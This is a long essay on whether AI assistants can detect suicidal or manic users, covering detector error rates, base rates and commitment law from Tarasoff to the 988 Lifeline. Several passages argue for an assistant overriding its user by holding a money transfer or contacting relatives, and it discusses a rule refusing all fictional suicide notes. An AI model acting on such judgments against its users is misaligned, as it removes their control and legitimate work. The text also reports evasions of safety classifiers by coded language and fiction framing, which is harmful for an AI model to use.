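*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), by Joseph Franklin and his colleagues, pooled 365 studies from the previous fifty years. It found that suicidal thoughts and behaviors were predicted only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that period. But the studies rarely looked at several risk factors together, and they lasted nearly ten years on average, so they are weak evidence about whether someone with several warning signs will act this week.

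Franklin's team hoped that machine learning would do better. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 statistical models covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models had good overall accuracy, but for most of them, 1 per cent or less of the people flagged as at risk of dying by suicide did so. This can happen because the usual measures of overall accuracy don't reflect how far false alarms outnumber correct ones when the outcome is rare.

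More recent models aren't much better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, most of which used health records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models rated as low risk more than half of those who later harmed or killed themselves. Of the people the models flagged as likely to die by suicide, 6 per cent did. Older risk questionnaires did about as well, with a pooled figure of 5.5 per cent in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues).

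The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how much an alarm should raise the odds of harm. The invented detector has a ratio of 90. Spittal and colleagues calculated averages between 6.5 and 9.9 for real models, so the invented detector is considerably better than those models, at least at predicting what people will do. If a model had the 45 per cent sensitivity they found for suicide and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms among the million users would be correct.

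Prediction works better where the base rate is high. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022) studied 1,818 people who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems. Of the quarter whom the best model ranked as most at risk, 30.7 per cent attempted suicide within a month. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports lower rates among outpatients at mental health clinics. Of the twentieth ranked as most at risk, 5.4 per cent attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26 per cent died by suicide.

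These tools can have clinical value if the response is cheap and harmless, although some critics conclude that they have none, an argument reviewed in *Suicide prediction models* (2020). Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which contacting flagged patients and following up with them was cost-effective even with a sensitivity of 17 per cent, provided the false positive rate was 5 per cent. They reply that most of the people who need help would still miss out. They would rather offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and aftercare, without ranking anyone first. An assistant could similarly offer support to anyone who seems distressed, without predicting who will act.

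### Recognising a crisis in text

Most tests of language models measure how well they can tell from a person's words that the person is in crisis now, which is easier than predicting harm. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by Verily, the health company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, it had a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.8 per cent. Half the messages showed a crisis, such as suicide risk or psychosis, and nine in ten of those were explicit. The other half were about things like appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis.

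On a second set of messages, collected by another company, the filter's sensitivity hardly changed but its false positive rate rose to 14 per cent. That would mean about 141,000 false alarms among the million users in the example. Nelson and colleagues concluded that people must check the alarms, because even the best models will produce a substantial number of false ones when crises are rare.

Real conversations are a better test. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot, by a team whose members mostly work for its maker. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how an AI judge had rated them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others. Its sensitivity in this sample was 100 per cent, but with only six cases the true figure could be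 as low as 54 per cent. The false positive rate of 0.8 per cent is more certain because it is based on 594 conversations.

So a false positive rate of about 1 per cent is realistic for recognising a crisis. 55 per cent of the judge's alarms were correct because one conversation in 100 on Ash contained what it was meant to detect. If only one in 10,000 did, about 1 per cent of the same judge's alarms would be correct.

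People also express suicidal thoughts in ways that software misses. One Ash user devised a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colors showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not trigger.

Tests on psychosis and mania are scarcer. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a classifier trained on Reddit posts to recognize delusional language. In a test, it caught 88 per cent of delusional posts, and 94 per cent of its flags were correct. The labels were based on which forum a person had posted in, not on a diagnosis, and two people who checked a sample by hand agreed with 80 per cent of them. Delusional posts were also far more common in the test than in everyday chats. The published figures imply a false positive rate between 2 and 6 per cent. At that rate, if 7 in 10,000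 users were writing this way, only 1 to 3 per cent of the classifier's flags would be correct.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

That rate of 7 in 10,000 comes from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, planning or intent.

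To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and estimated how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the figures "may change materially". The announcement doesn't give a sensitivity or a false positive rate. Small errors matter at these rates, because 0.15 per cent is 1,500 people in every million users, and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would account for about 1,000 of them. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

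Other figures in the announcement measure judgements of ChatGPT's answers, not how accurately it identifies users in danger. The clinicians whom OpenAI consulted agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether answers were desirable. The company's test scores also concern the answers, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests use deliberately difficult cases.

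Comparing the 1,500 with the survey gives a rough upper limit on what these signs can predict. If ChatGPT's users attempt suicide as often as American adults, about 170 in every million will do so in a given week. Even if all of them gave explicit signs first, only about one in nine users showing such signs would make an attempt that week. The real share must be lower, since some people who attempt suicide tell nobody beforehand.

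### From distress to action

The tests on chats measure agreement with a reader's judgment of the text, and none followed the users to find out what they did. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compared a model with psychologists on transcripts from a German crisis line. They used a scale that counts risk factors such as hopelessness and recent losses, and they note that it does not measure anyone's probability of suicide.

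Even knowing exactly who is seriously thinking about suicide would be a poor way to predict who will attempt it. According to SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026), 13.9 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2025, and about 15 per cent of them made an attempt that year. About a tenth of those who made an attempt reported no serious thoughts of suicide.

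Language models have had modest results in predicting suicide. In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) tested models on clinical notes from 4,584 American veterans who had died by suicide and about five times as many who had not. Given one patient from each group, the best text-only model would rank the one who died as higher risk 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding other data from patients' records raised this to 75 per cent. The task was unusually hard because the researchers had matched the two groups on an existing risk score and removed notes from the last days before each death. They also used older models that turn text into numbers rather than conversational models, so a current assistant might do better.

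Monahan and Wexler distinguished between how sure a court must be and how likely the harm must be, and the difference between recognising and predicting is the same. In case A, the user has stated a plan and a date, so an assistant can be almost certain of the present facts, but it is much less clear how likely the user is to die.

In the survey, about four in ten of the adults who made a suicide plan in 2025 also made an attempt that year. Most attempts are not fatal. Spittal and colleagues estimated that about 2 per cent of people treated in hospital for self-harm die by suicide in the year after they leave. A person who has named next Friday is probably in more immediate danger than most of those patients, so a risk of death above 1 per cent is plausible, but 10 per cent would be five times those patients' risk for a whole year. On the invented figures used earlier, this would support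 messaging a friend the user had chosen, but probably not a relative they hadn't chosen. Someone who counts a survived attempt as a grave harm, as many people would, could reasonably support more intervention.

In case B the assistant needs to judge the user's present state, which is easier than predicting an action. The threshold for delaying the transfer was a 2 per cent chance of mania. Starting from OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent, reaching that threshold would take evidence about thirty times as common among manic users as among others. Typing fast late at night is far too common among other users to qualify, but an abrupt order to move one's life savings before morning might.

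### What an assistant can and can't observe

An assistant has some advantages over a doctor who meets a patient once. It may have months of conversations to compare with the current one, so it could notice when a normally cautious user suddenly becomes reckless. It is also available when people are at their worst. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, found that their participants were most likely to type about suicide between midnight and six in the morning.

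Users may also tell an AI assistant more. In the emergency department study, patients' own answers predicted suicide attempts in the next month better than clinicians' assessments did, scoring 0.76 against 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An assistant can ask the same questions, but *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* warns that patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully, and users who expect the assistant to alert someone else will have a reason to lie.

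Constant monitoring also gives a detector many chances to be wrong. If each week it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the users who are in no danger, and its errors are independent from week to week, it will flag about 41 per cent of them at least once in a year. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers and nurses, which is not much fairer.

A doctor can see that a patient hasn't washed, smell alcohol on his breath, or notice that his cheerful answers don't match his face. She can phone his sister, who may say that he gave away his dog last week. An assistant that works only from text has none of this information unless the user describes it. It also usually can't verify who is typing, which might be the account holder, a worried friend trying out what to say, or a teenager using a parent's account.

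The company also rarely learns what happened to a user. Researchers can link hospital records to death certificates, as Levy and colleagues did, to find out which predictions were wrong. When a user stops writing, the company can't tell whether she died, recovered or started using another service. Without some record of outcomes, more conversations will make a detector better at recognising distress but not necessarily at predicting suicide.

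### The novelist and other false alarms

Many people write about suicide without meaning to do it. Bloom and colleagues collected what adolescents typed on their own phones, which is some of the most realistic evidence available, though adults may write differently. GPT-4o mini, an older, small language model, flagged 86 per cent of the entries about suicide, but only 36 per cent of the entries it flagged were about suicide at all. For a word list made for young people, 57 per cent of flagged entries were about suicide.

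Staff then read more than 8,000 entries that the word list had flagged in one group. About half were about suicide. Of those, roughly 20 per cent were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5 per cent expressed the writer's own sincere, current suicidal thoughts or behavior. So about one flagged entry in thirteen was the kind an alert would be meant for.

In case D, the novelist's request contains the words a detector is built to flag. Suppose novelists attempt suicide as often as other adults, and people about to make an attempt are twenty times as likely as others to ask for a fictional suicide note. The figure of twenty is a guess and probably too high. Under these assumptions, the chance that this novelist will attempt suicide this week is only about 1 in 300, and the chance of a death is much smaller. The request alone is therefore very weak evidence of danger.

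Developers can train models to rely less on alarming words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes harmless training prompts that look dangerous, including some in which the user clearly presents dark themes as fiction. But people in danger can also claim to be writing fiction. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to questions about suicide and self-harm, six of the seven models they tested gave harmful answers more often. An assistant that believes every such claim will miss some people in danger, so it should also look at the rest of the conversation. A novelist usually has a plot and a character with a name and a history, while a person in danger may keep returning to their own life.

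### Errors across languages and groups

A detector's average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Nelson and colleagues tested their filter only in English. They note that language models often transfer well to other languages, but they did not check whether theirs does. Thomas and colleagues used German chats, all from female users aged 14 to 25. OpenAI's announcement gives a single figure for all of ChatGPT's users. None of these sources shows how often a detector wrongly flags someone writing in Hindi or Yoruba, or an immigrant who translates an idiom about death word for word.

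The evidence about age is better. Bloom and colleagues found that word lists built for other settings did worse on adolescents' messages than the list made for them. Even that list did much worse in a younger group with fewer suicidal thoughts, where 0.06 per cent of entries were about suicide, compared with 0.44 per cent in the older groups.

A detector can treat two groups unequally even if its sensitivity and false positive rate are the same for both. In the 2025 survey, 2.9 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had attempted suicide in the past year, about three times the adult rate. With the error rates in the original example, nearly 5 per cent of alarms about adolescents would be correct, but only 1.5 per cent of those about adults. To make its alarms equally reliable for both groups, a company would have to require stronger signs before flagging adults, and would then miss more adults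 in danger.

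## Hearings, independent decision-makers and review

If most alarms are false, the people they concern need a way to find out about them and object. Police officers and doctors also make mistakes, and states guard against those mistakes with due process. These are the procedures owed to a person before or soon after they lose their liberty, such as notice and a hearing.

### One patient and the clock

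Suppose a woman in Los Angeles tells her sister that she plans to kill herself. The sister calls the police, and an officer takes the woman to hospital. California's Lanterman-Petris-Short Act then sets the timetable.

| When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The officer tells her that she is not under arrest and records the reasons for detaining her | The officer |
| By 72 hours | The hospital releases her, agrees a voluntary stay, or certifies her for up to 14 more days and gives her written reasons | Two professionals |
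| Within four days of certification | She has a hearing, with a lawyer or patients' advocate to help her | A hearing officer from outside the hospital |
| Any time after certification | She can ask a court to release her, with a public defender if she can't afford a lawyer | A judge |
| About day 17 | The hospital can certify her for 14 more days if she is still in imminent danger of suicide | Two professionals, with a judge if she asks |
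| About day 31 | The hospital must let her go unless another ground applies | No one |

At the four-day hearing the hospital needs to show only probable cause, which means reasonable grounds based on facts. To keep her much longer, the county would have to ask for a conservatorship and prove she was gravely disabled. She could demand a jury, which would have to find grave disability beyond reasonable doubt. The conservatorship would expire after a year unless somebody petitioned to renew it. She could also appeal, but an appeal against a 14-day hold would usually come too late to help her.

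The 31-day limit applies even if she is still suicidal, which is a real drawback. But it also prevents a series of cautious doctors from holding her for fifteen years, as Donaldson's doctors held him.

Other states allow shorter or longer periods before any further review. SAMHSA's *Civil Commitment and the Mental Health Care Continuum* (2019) gives a range from 23 hours in North Dakota to 60 days in New York, where doctors can certify a patient without a court order. A New York patient gets a lawyer but has a hearing only if she asks for one.

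In England she would go to a tribunal of a judge, a doctor and a third member with relevant experience. Doctors can detain a patient for up to 28 days for assessment, or for up to six months at first for treatment, and she can apply to the tribunal during either period. The hospital has to justify the detention. If a patient held for treatment never applies, the hospital must eventually refer her case itself, which protects people who are too ill or discouraged to apply.

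The European Convention on Human Rights entitles every detained person to have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful. In Winterwerp's case the European Court of Human Rights added that a psychiatric patient held for a long or indefinite period must be able to return to a court at reasonable intervals, because he may recover. In *X v. United Kingdom* (1981) the same court held that the reviewing body must be able to order release. The English tribunal did not meet this requirement because, for certain offenders in psychiatric hospitals, it could only advise the Home Secretary at the time.

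### How much procedure is enough

American courts usually answer this question with a test from a case about disability benefits. George Eldridge received benefits for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more evidence. He disputed the findings in writing, but the agency stopped the payments. He could have had a full hearing later, but he sued because he wanted one before the payments stopped.

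In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much additional procedure would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and work that more procedure would require.

Eldridge lost. On the first point, the justices said that he would get full back pay if he won, and that these benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on need. They conceded that a claimant might wait more than a year. On the second, they thought that written medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and that a claimant who had seen the agency's reasons and his own file could answer them in writing. On the third, they were concerned about cost, because everyone facing a cut would have good reason to demand a hearing if payments continued in the meantime.

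The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate was 3.3 per cent overall but 58.6 per cent among reconsidered decisions that claimants then appealed. The majority found neither figure decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. The majority held that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions."

Justice Brennan's dissent shows how the first step can go wrong. While Eldridge waited, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and they all had to sleep in one bed. Back pay does not undo that harm, so anyone who uses the test has to consider what a mistake does to a person before someone corrects it.

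The test binds governments, not private companies, but a company can ask the same questions. In case B, where an apparently manic user orders the assistant to invest their life savings tonight, the interest at stake is control of the money for a few hours. Losing that control is a modest harm if the offer is still open tomorrow and a serious one if it closes at midnight.

The risk of a mistake is high, because the earlier calculation supported a delay at a 2 per cent chance of mania, and at that level 49 of every 50 delays would fall on somebody who wasn't manic. More procedure could therefore prevent many mistakes, especially if the assistant explains why it is hesitating. A user with a sound plan can then mention the contract they signed in March or the adviser they have been talking to. A stranger on the company's night staff reading the same hurried messages would probably add less. An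 explanation also costs the company almost nothing, while staff who can answer within minutes all night are expensive.

So the assistant should give its reasons and listen to the answer before it holds the transfer. If it still decides to hold it, a person with the power to release the money should look at the case by morning, or sooner if the user can point to a real deadline. This is less than a hearing in advance, and is acceptable mainly because the company can give the money back.

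### A prisoner, a child and a man who thought he was in heaven

The notice that Eldridge received is one of the protections in *Vitek v. Jones* (1980). Jones was serving a sentence for robbery in Nebraska. In solitary confinement he set his mattress on fire and burned himself badly, and the state later moved him to a mental hospital because a doctor or psychologist had found that the prison couldn't treat him properly. Nebraska argued that a man already in prison had no further liberty to lose. The Supreme Court disagreed, because being classed as mentally ill and forced into treatment is different in kind from imprisonment. Before such a transfer, the state had to provide:

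- written notice that it was considering the move;
- a hearing, after enough time to prepare, at which the prisoner could see the evidence and reply;
- a chance to call and question witnesses, unless there was good cause to refuse;
- an independent decision-maker;
- written reasons and a statement of the evidence;
- qualified and independent help.

The state had said the question was medical. The justices accepted this but thought the subtlety of psychiatric diagnosis made mistakes more likely, which was a reason to hold a hearing.

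Two of these requirements were weaker than they sound. The decision-maker could work for the prison or the hospital. Four justices would have given every poor prisoner a lawyer, but Justice Powell, who cast the deciding vote, thought a psychiatrist or even a competent layman could assist the prisoner instead.

Notice is hard to apply to case A. A hospital can explain its reasons to a suicidal woman once she is in a safe place. If a company tells her it is about to phone her family, she may close the chat or attempt suicide sooner than she had planned. That risk could justify telling her after the call, but not keeping the call secret permanently.

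In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Supreme Court required less procedure for committing children than a lower court had. Georgia allowed parents to place children in state mental hospitals without a hearing. J.R. had lived in seven foster homes before the state had him admitted at age seven. J.L. was six when his mother asked a hospital to take him. The lower court had held that the children were entitled to a hearing before an impartial tribunal.

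The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Burger presumed that parents act out of affection for their children. He worried that a courtroom fight would damage families who had to live together afterwards, and that hearings would take psychiatrists away from patients. But because some parents do want to be rid of a child, he required a neutral person, who could be a staff doctor, to investigate the child's background and interview the child, with the power to refuse admission. Equally independent reviews had to follow periodically.

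At least one hospital, in Atlanta, used the power to refuse admission, turning away about a quarter of the children whom community clinics referred to it. Still, relying on doctors' good faith is a concern because stays were long, averaging 92 days at one Georgia hospital and 346 at another.

Burger's argument is weakest when the parents are absent. He applied the same rule to wards of the state like J.R., although he admitted that such a child may have no adult who knows him well and cares for him deeply. The argument would be even weaker for an adult user, since no one presumes that a company cares deeply for its customers. His description of a neutral reviewer does carry over to AI. An employee could fill the role if she had information beyond the detector's score and were free to decide that an alert was unnecessary without risking her job. A second language model reading the same messages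 under the same instructions would not be independent in any useful sense.

In 1981 someone found Darrell Burch wandering along a Florida highway, bruised and disoriented. He was hallucinating and believed he was "in heaven". Staff gave him forms requesting voluntary admission, and he signed them, though he later said he didn't remember doing so. He spent five months in hospitals without a hearing, because voluntary patients don't get one.

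In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Burch could sue the hospital's staff. It held only that his complaint, if true, described a violation of due process. More broadly, the Court reasoned that staff couldn't simply accept a signature, because some people asking for psychiatric treatment would foreseeably be unable to consent to it. A patient like Burch was also unlikely to use a voluntary patient's right to ask for discharge.

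*Zinermon* is a good reason for companies to give little weight to a user's agreement made during a crisis, when the user may be as confused as Burch was.

### Hearings as they happen

In *Parham*, Burger doubted that hearings protect patients much, and cited studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which the average commitment hearing lasted between 3.8 and 9.2 minutes. Hearings that short leave little time to examine a psychiatrist's prediction. But the figures are half a century old, and they support longer hearings at least as well as no hearings.

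Hearings have problems besides their length. The sociologist Carol Warren watched hearings in California and found that psychiatrists, lawyers and judges tended to cooperate to hospitalise people they believed needed it. SAMHSA reports that critics have called the process a "charade". Some lawyers argue hard for what their client wants, while others work towards what they think would be good for her. Lawyers of the second kind may be kind and may even be right, but they leave the patient with nobody at the hearing to argue her side. Powell's opinion in *Vitek* doesn't settle which approach a lawyer should take, because he called for a helper free to act "solely in the inmate's best interest", and a lawyer who thinks the client belongs in hospital can claim to be doing that.

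In the Indiana case *A.A. v. Eskenazi*, a lawyer heard that his client was agitated and, without meeting him, waived the man's right to attend his hearing. The court committed the man in his absence. Indiana's supreme court later cancelled the order, holding that only the patient can waive this right, and must do so knowingly and voluntarily.

Such waivers are legal in most of the country. In *A Proposal for the Capacity to Stipulate to Civil Commitment*, Zhong, Moreno and Wasser (2023) searched the statutes of all fifty states for rules that let a patient waive the hearing, choose not to attend it, or accept commitment without contesting it.

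| What the state's law provides | States |
|---|---|
| The patient can waive, but must be competent to do so | 10 |
| The patient can waive, with no mention of competence | 15, including California |
| Someone else, such as a lawyer or judge, can waive for the patient | 11 |
| No hearing unless the patient asks | 1 (New York) |
| Nothing on the subject | 13 |

A state may hold a patient because it thinks she can't judge what is good for her, and then accept her judgment that she doesn't need a hearing. She also gives up more by accepting commitment than by agreeing to stay voluntarily. If a voluntary patient changes her mind, the hospital must release her or start commitment proceedings. A committed patient has to wait for the order to end or ask for a review, and she may lose the right to own a gun. Zhong and colleagues report that some patients in Arizona accept commitment because they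 believe, often wrongly, that it is the quickest way out.

They propose that a clinician should first check that the patient understands what she is giving up, including the chance that the state would fail to prove its case. This is sensible, but they have in mind the clinician who is already assessing whether she should be committed, and someone who has just concluded that she belongs in hospital isn't the best judge of whether she should contest the commitment.

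No one has published figures on how often patients waive their hearings. SAMHSA notes that nobody knows how many people are released or become voluntary patients before a hearing, though the number may be large. In England the tribunal discharges only a small minority of the patients whose cases it hears. A low rate could mean that tribunals defer to doctors, or that doctors release patients with doubtful cases before the hearing. The same ambiguity arose in the dispute over reversals in *Mathews*, and it would arise if a company cited a low rate of successful appeals as proof that its overrides were sound. That rate would also omit people who never appealed, some of whom, like Burch, were incapable of doing so.

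### Consent given in advance

Some of the Arizona patients who accept commitment understand what they are choosing. By the hearing, they have started to recover and could become voluntary patients. They choose a year-long order instead so that, if they relapse and stop taking their medication, doctors can bring them back before they become dangerous.

Such a patient is binding her future self. She can do this more directly with an advance directive, which sets out what others should do if she becomes unwell. She can use it to refuse treatment as well as request it. In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), a federal appeals court stopped Vermont from setting aside committed patients' advance refusals of medication, because the state did not treat other patients' refusals the same way.

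A Ulysses contract is an advance directive that tells others to follow it even if the person who made it objects at the time. Washington State lets a person make one that she cannot revoke while incapacitated, and use it to consent in advance to a short stay in a psychiatric hospital.

These contracts are controversial because both sets of wishes belong to the same person, and it isn't obvious why the earlier ones should take priority. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that respecting a person means respecting the judgments she made about her life when she was able to make them, even if illness later changes what she asks for. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this can sacrifice a living patient to the values of someone who, in effect, no longer exists. They mainly discussed dementia. A woman who once dreaded it may be happy now that she has it,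 and it seems harsh to let her die of a treatable infection because of a document that means nothing to her.

Dresser's objection has less force against a contract about mania, because the person who wrote the instructions usually recovers and has to live with the consequences of the episode, such as an empty bank account. But some people value their elated periods and would call their cautious self dull. It would be wrong to assume that the sad or sober self is always the real one, so a contract is fair only if the person chose it freely and can cancel it when well.

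Someone must also decide when the contract applies. If the person's refusal is enough to trigger it, she can never change her mind, because every change of mind would count as a symptom. A precise trigger avoids this. During a calm month, the user in case B could have told the assistant to hold any transfer above a certain sum until noon the next day, and to wait a week before applying any change to that instruction. The assistant would then need to check only the amount and the time, without diagnosing the user.

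Case C shows the limit of such documents. Suppose the dialysis patient had signed a form ten years ago asking for every possible treatment. The form would have no force today, because an advance directive applies only when a person has lost the capacity to decide, and this patient still has that capacity.

### One case or a general rule

Early in the twentieth century, the city of Denver paved a street and charged the owners of the land beside it according to how much the work had benefited each plot. The owners could complain in writing, but the city gave them no chance to speak. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing, however brief and informal.

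Seven years later a landowner complained that Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent without hearing from any of the owners. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Court unanimously rejected the complaint. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects everybody, a state cannot give each person a direct voice, and that people are protected by their power, direct or indirect, over those who make the rule. He distinguished the earlier case because it concerned a few people whom the city had singled out for individual reasons.

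A company that runs an assistant makes both kinds of decision. It makes a general rule when it sets the score at which a detector flags a conversation, and a decision about one person when it phones a user's brother. In the earlier example, an engineer who let the false positive rate rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent would add about nine thousand false alarms for every million users. Individual reviews might correct some of those alarms, but a reviewer looking at a single conversation could not see that the setting was the problem.

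Holmes's answer doesn't work well here because users can't vote the company out. They can leave, but a person who depends on an assistant late at night may have nowhere better to go, and she can't compare error rates that companies don't publish. Elected governments can regulate the companies, which restores some of the control Holmes meant. A company could also publish its criteria, ask people who have been suicidal what they think of them, and let outsiders measure how often it makes mistakes. Some users will learn from the published criteria which words to avoid. But people need to see a rule before they can object to it, and states publish their grounds for commitment despite the same risk.

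The novelist in case D needs this sort of remedy. If a company forbids its assistant to write any suicide note, a reviewer who applies the rule correctly will turn the novelist down again, so only a change to the rule will help. The user in case A may accept a rule that allows alerts when there is a plan and a date. She needs someone to read what she wrote and check whether her family are the people she is afraid of before phoning them.

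## When those who hear of a danger may or must break confidence

A psychologist who hears that a patient means to kill himself usually can't detain him. She can keep talking to him or tell someone with more power to act, such as a relative, a hospital or the police. Crisis lines and the companies that run AI assistants are in much the same position. The law deals with them mostly through rules about confidential information. Some of these rules let the psychologist decide whether to speak, while others require her to, and she can be sued or punished if she stays silent.

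### The duty to protect other people

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained Poddar briefly, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

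In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that the facts her parents alleged allowed them to sue the therapists. A therapist who decides that a patient is a serious danger to someone else, or who should have decided so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. That may mean warning that person, calling the police or taking other steps.

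Ordinarily nobody has to warn a stranger about what a third person might do. The majority made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with the patient. The campus police had let Poddar go, but they had no such relationship with him or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than they are right. The court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit a sex offender, partly because such predictions are uncertain. The majority saw no conflict, because a warning doesn't lock anyone up. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. This agrees with the formula for thresholds, since a needless warning usually harms the patient much less than a needless detention.

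The therapists also argued that patients would stop confiding in them. The majority answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." But it accepted that therapy encourages patients to voice threats and that few carry them out, so it said a therapist should disclose a threat only when necessary to avert danger to others, and even then discreetly.

States soon narrowed the duty. In 1985 California's legislature limited it to cases where the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist there is no longer liable merely because she should have foreseen the danger. Justice Mosk had wanted a similar limit in 1976, when he agreed with the result only because these therapists had in fact predicted the killing. Texas never adopted the duty. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a psychiatrist's patient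 had said he felt like killing his stepfather, and later killed him. A Texas statute allowed therapists to report such a danger to the police or to medical staff, but the state's supreme court declined to require it.

### Danger to the patient

The rules on self-harm are looser. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had killed herself sued her psychiatrist for not telling them that she was suicidal. A California appeal court refused to extend *Tarasoff*. It accepted that a psychiatrist owes a suicidal patient reasonable care and can be liable for failing to provide it, but held that he didn't have to break her confidence to warn her family.

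The difference is justified because Tarasoff couldn't protect herself from a threat she had never heard of, while a suicidal patient knows about the danger and may have come to the psychiatrist because of it. If fear of disclosure drives the patient away from treatment, the rule harms the person it is meant to protect.

US health privacy law permits disclosure in both situations and requires it in neither. The federal privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health law, has an exception at 45 CFR 164.512(j), whose wording appears in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. A hospital or therapist "may" disclose a patient's information without consent if two things are true:

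- they believe in good faith that speaking is needed to avert or reduce a "serious and imminent threat" to anyone's health or safety;
- the person they tell is reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat.

The disclosure must also be consistent with other law and with professional ethics, so a state can set stricter limits. The recipient can be a relative, a friend, a caregiver or a police officer. In its guidance *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat*, the federal health department (HHS) promises not to "second guess" a health professional's good-faith belief that the danger was serious and imminent.

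This is a generous standard, because a doctor needs only an honest belief to phone a patient's mother, but must eventually convince somebody independent to keep the patient in hospital. Doctors are presumably trusted this far because they have a license to lose, are trained to judge such dangers and have usually met the patient. A technology company's employee reading a flagged conversation may lack all three. HIPAA also doesn't normally apply to consumer chatbots, because it covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors.

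Online services have a different permission. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids them to give the contents of customers' messages to the government, except when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to "any person" requires disclosure without delay. As Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, the Act does not require a provider to use this exception, and Canadian law is similar, so OpenAI broke no law by not reporting a user later suspected of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the Act applies to a chatbot, the emergency exception in case A would cover telling the authorities but not the user's sister, although calling the police is usually the more drastic step.

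Van Dort wants to require companies to report serious threats to a tip line, where experts would decide whether to inform the police. She points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires online platforms to report some threats to life. The EU requirement concerns suspected crimes, so it wouldn't normally cover a user who threatens only himself. Her tip line would at least take the decision to inform the police away from the company, but a company that can be fined for failing to report, and not for reporting needlessly, will tend to report too much.

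### How the 988 Lifeline decides

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 local crisis centers that people can call, text or message online. It received 23.3 million contacts between July 2022 and spring 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*. Its centers must follow its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which sets out how a conversation leads to a decision, roughly as follows.

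1. The counselor asks everyone, usually within five minutes, about suicidal thoughts in the past few days and any self-harm that day.
2. If the person has had such thoughts, the counselor asks about their desire to die, intent and capability, and about what might hold them back.
3. If the risk is imminent, the counselor tries to agree on a way to keep the person safe, starting with the least invasive.
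4. If the person won't or can't take part, or has already begun an attempt, the counselor must send emergency services, with or without consent.

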